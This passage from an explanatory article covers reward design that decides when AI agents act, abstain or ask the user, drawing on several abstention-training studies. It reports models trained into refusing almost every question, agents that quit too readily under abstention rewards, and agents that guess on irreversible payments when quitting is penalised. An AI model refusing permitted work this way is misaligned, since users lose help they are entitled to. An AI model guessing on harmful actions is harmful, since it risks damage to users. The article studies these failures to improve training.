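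This limit holds only if the true situation was on the list to begin with. If the program omits it with probability β, the limit rises to β + (1 − β)α, which is 14.5% for α = 5% and β = 10%. The limit also applies to only one decision, so the total risk grows with every further action, as it does with a shield that judges each action separately.

Akewar and Ranjan tested the procedure with α = 5% in a small simulator that contained no language model, so the results don't come from prompting or training one.

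| Method | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the most plausible situation | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Check one situation at random, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% |
| SafeCommit without checks | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% |
| SafeCommit with up to two checks | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% |

Most of the improvement comes from making any check, but choosing the check well nearly halves the remaining unsafe actions. With two checks, the program never needed its fallback, so the experiment doesn't test whether it would choose correctly among deferring, escalating and abstaining.

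### When quitting pays

In training, the rewards determine how sure an agent has to be before it acts. Suppose success earns 1 point, harm costs L points and quitting earns nothing. If the agent succeeds with probability q and otherwise does harm, acting returns q − L(1 − q) on average. This is more than quitting returns if

q > L/(1 + L).

With L = 9, the agent should act only if its chance of success is above 90%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) recommends stating such a threshold in the instructions of ordinary benchmarks, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a threshold of t. The paper's example for a 75% threshold uses a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.

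With two equally likely Bitcoin addresses, sending the money has an expected return of 0.5 − 4.5 = −4, so quitting is better. If asking the user deducts 0.1 points and the user always knows the right address, asking returns 0.9, which is better still. An agent that can only act or quit during training never learns that asking is better.

The 90% threshold applies only if every failure does harm. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time, does harm 2% of the time and fails harmlessly the rest of the time. Its expected return from acting is 0.6 − 9 × 0.02 = 0.42, so it should try. A designer should estimate the chance of harm separately from the chance of failure.

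If quitting earns k points, where a negative k is a penalty, the threshold becomes (L + k)/(1 + L). The table shows this threshold for L = 9.

| Points for quitting | Chance of success above which acting pays |
|---|---|
| −9 | 0% |
| −5 | 40% |
| −1 | 80% |
| 0 | 90% |
| +0.5 | 95% |
| +1 | never |

If quitting lost the agent 5 points, it would pick one of the two Bitcoin addresses at random, because guessing loses only 4 points on average. Like a penalty for emergency braking, this discourages the action that prevents harm. A reward for quitting makes the agent quit too readily. With a reward of 0.5, an agent with a 94% chance of success quits, even though acting would earn an average of 0.94 − 9 × 0.06 = 0.40 points and quitting achieves nothing for the user.

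Many benchmarks give 1 point for success and none for failing or quitting. L is then zero, so any chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular benchmarks and found this grading in nine, including SWE-bench, which tests agents on real software problems.

### Training models to abstain

In question answering, quitting means replying "I don't know", and the harm to avoid is a wrong answer. In *TruthRL* (2025), rewarding a model only for correct answers soon reduced such replies to almost zero, as expected from the arithmetic. When wrong answers earned −1 and abstaining earned 0, the model continued to abstain on some questions.

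In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical exam questions with four possible answers, varying the reward for abstaining. Correct answers earned 1 point and wrong ones lost 1. The last two columns give the shares of "I don't know" responses and wrong answers after training.

| Points for "I don't know" | Calculated bar | Granite, 2 billion parameters | Qwen, 4 billion parameters |
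|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0%, 51% wrong | 0%, 39% wrong |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7%, 46% wrong | 7%, 33% wrong |
| 0 | 50% | 78%, 6% wrong | 16%, 27% wrong |
| +0.3 | 65% | 100%, 0% wrong | 41%, 10% wrong |

When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, a random guess scored at least as well on average as abstaining, and neither model abstained. As the reward rose to +0.3, Qwen's correct answers fell from 61% to 48%, but its wrong answers fell much further. Counting +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, Qwen's score per 100 questions rose from 21 to 38. Granite's score rose from −2 at a reward of −0.5 to 9 at a reward of 0, then fell to 0 at +0.3, where it abstained on every question. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences may be due to chance.

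Some designs set a different reward for abstaining on each question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains agents that search for information, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 1 − p for abstaining, where p is the estimated chance of success. Answering has the higher expected reward when p > 1 − p, so the agent should answer only if its chance of success is above 50%. Subtracting an optional penalty of 0.2 from the reward for abstaining lowers this threshold to 40%. *TIAR* (2026) gives 1 − 2p for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which also puts the threshold at 50%. A threshold of 50% is far too low for an irreversible bank transfer, though it may suit a quiz.

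A higher penalty for errors doesn't always make a model more reluctant to answer. Many training programs use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four responses are wrong and four abstain. With a penalty of L = 9, the rewards are −9 and 0, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the adjusted rewards are −1 and +1. With L = 1, the adjusted rewards are also −1 and +1, so the size of the penalty has no effect here.

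*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes earlier failures to train one model that adapts to a confidence target stated in the prompt to this division. Its method omits the division and gradually scales down the rewards for high targets so that large penalties don't dominate training. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the paper's smaller model went from abstaining on 19% of questions to abstaining on 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.

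Training can also make a model refuse almost everything. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained a small model on a mix of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong, on which answering every question lost points on average. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering the easier questions fell from 1 to less than 0.01. When they forced it to answer, it still got 94% to 97% of the easier questions right.

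Training on the hard questions made the model answer less often, and this carried over to the easy ones because the same parameters control whether it answers both kinds. If the model answers with probability P, the training signal for that decision is proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 at P = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at P = 0.001. Designers often add a penalty for straying from the original model, but its effect on the decision shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, so the training curve appears to show progress. In one run, a larger model recovered, but only after more than 6,000 steps.

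*KARL* (2026) describes a similar "abstention trap" early in training, when most of the groups from which a model learns about abstaining contain wrong answers but no correct ones. He and colleagues' model may have escaped this trap because they also trained it with low bars, where answering usually earns more reward than abstaining.

Che and colleagues address this by having the model answer every question during training and estimate its confidence in each answer. The reward depends on both the answer and the accuracy of the estimate. After training, a separate program withholds answers whose confidence is below a set threshold. This method raised the small model's accuracy from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it was confident enough to answer from 47% to about 80%. The designer can also change the threshold without retraining, for example by using 50% for a draft email and 99% for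 a payment.

None of these experiments trained an agent with tools that could do serious damage. Training that has a model answer every question would have such an agent attempt every task, including those it should refuse, so the training would have to be done in a simulator. The agent would also have to estimate the chance of harm, because a payment can go through exactly as requested and still reach the wrong person.
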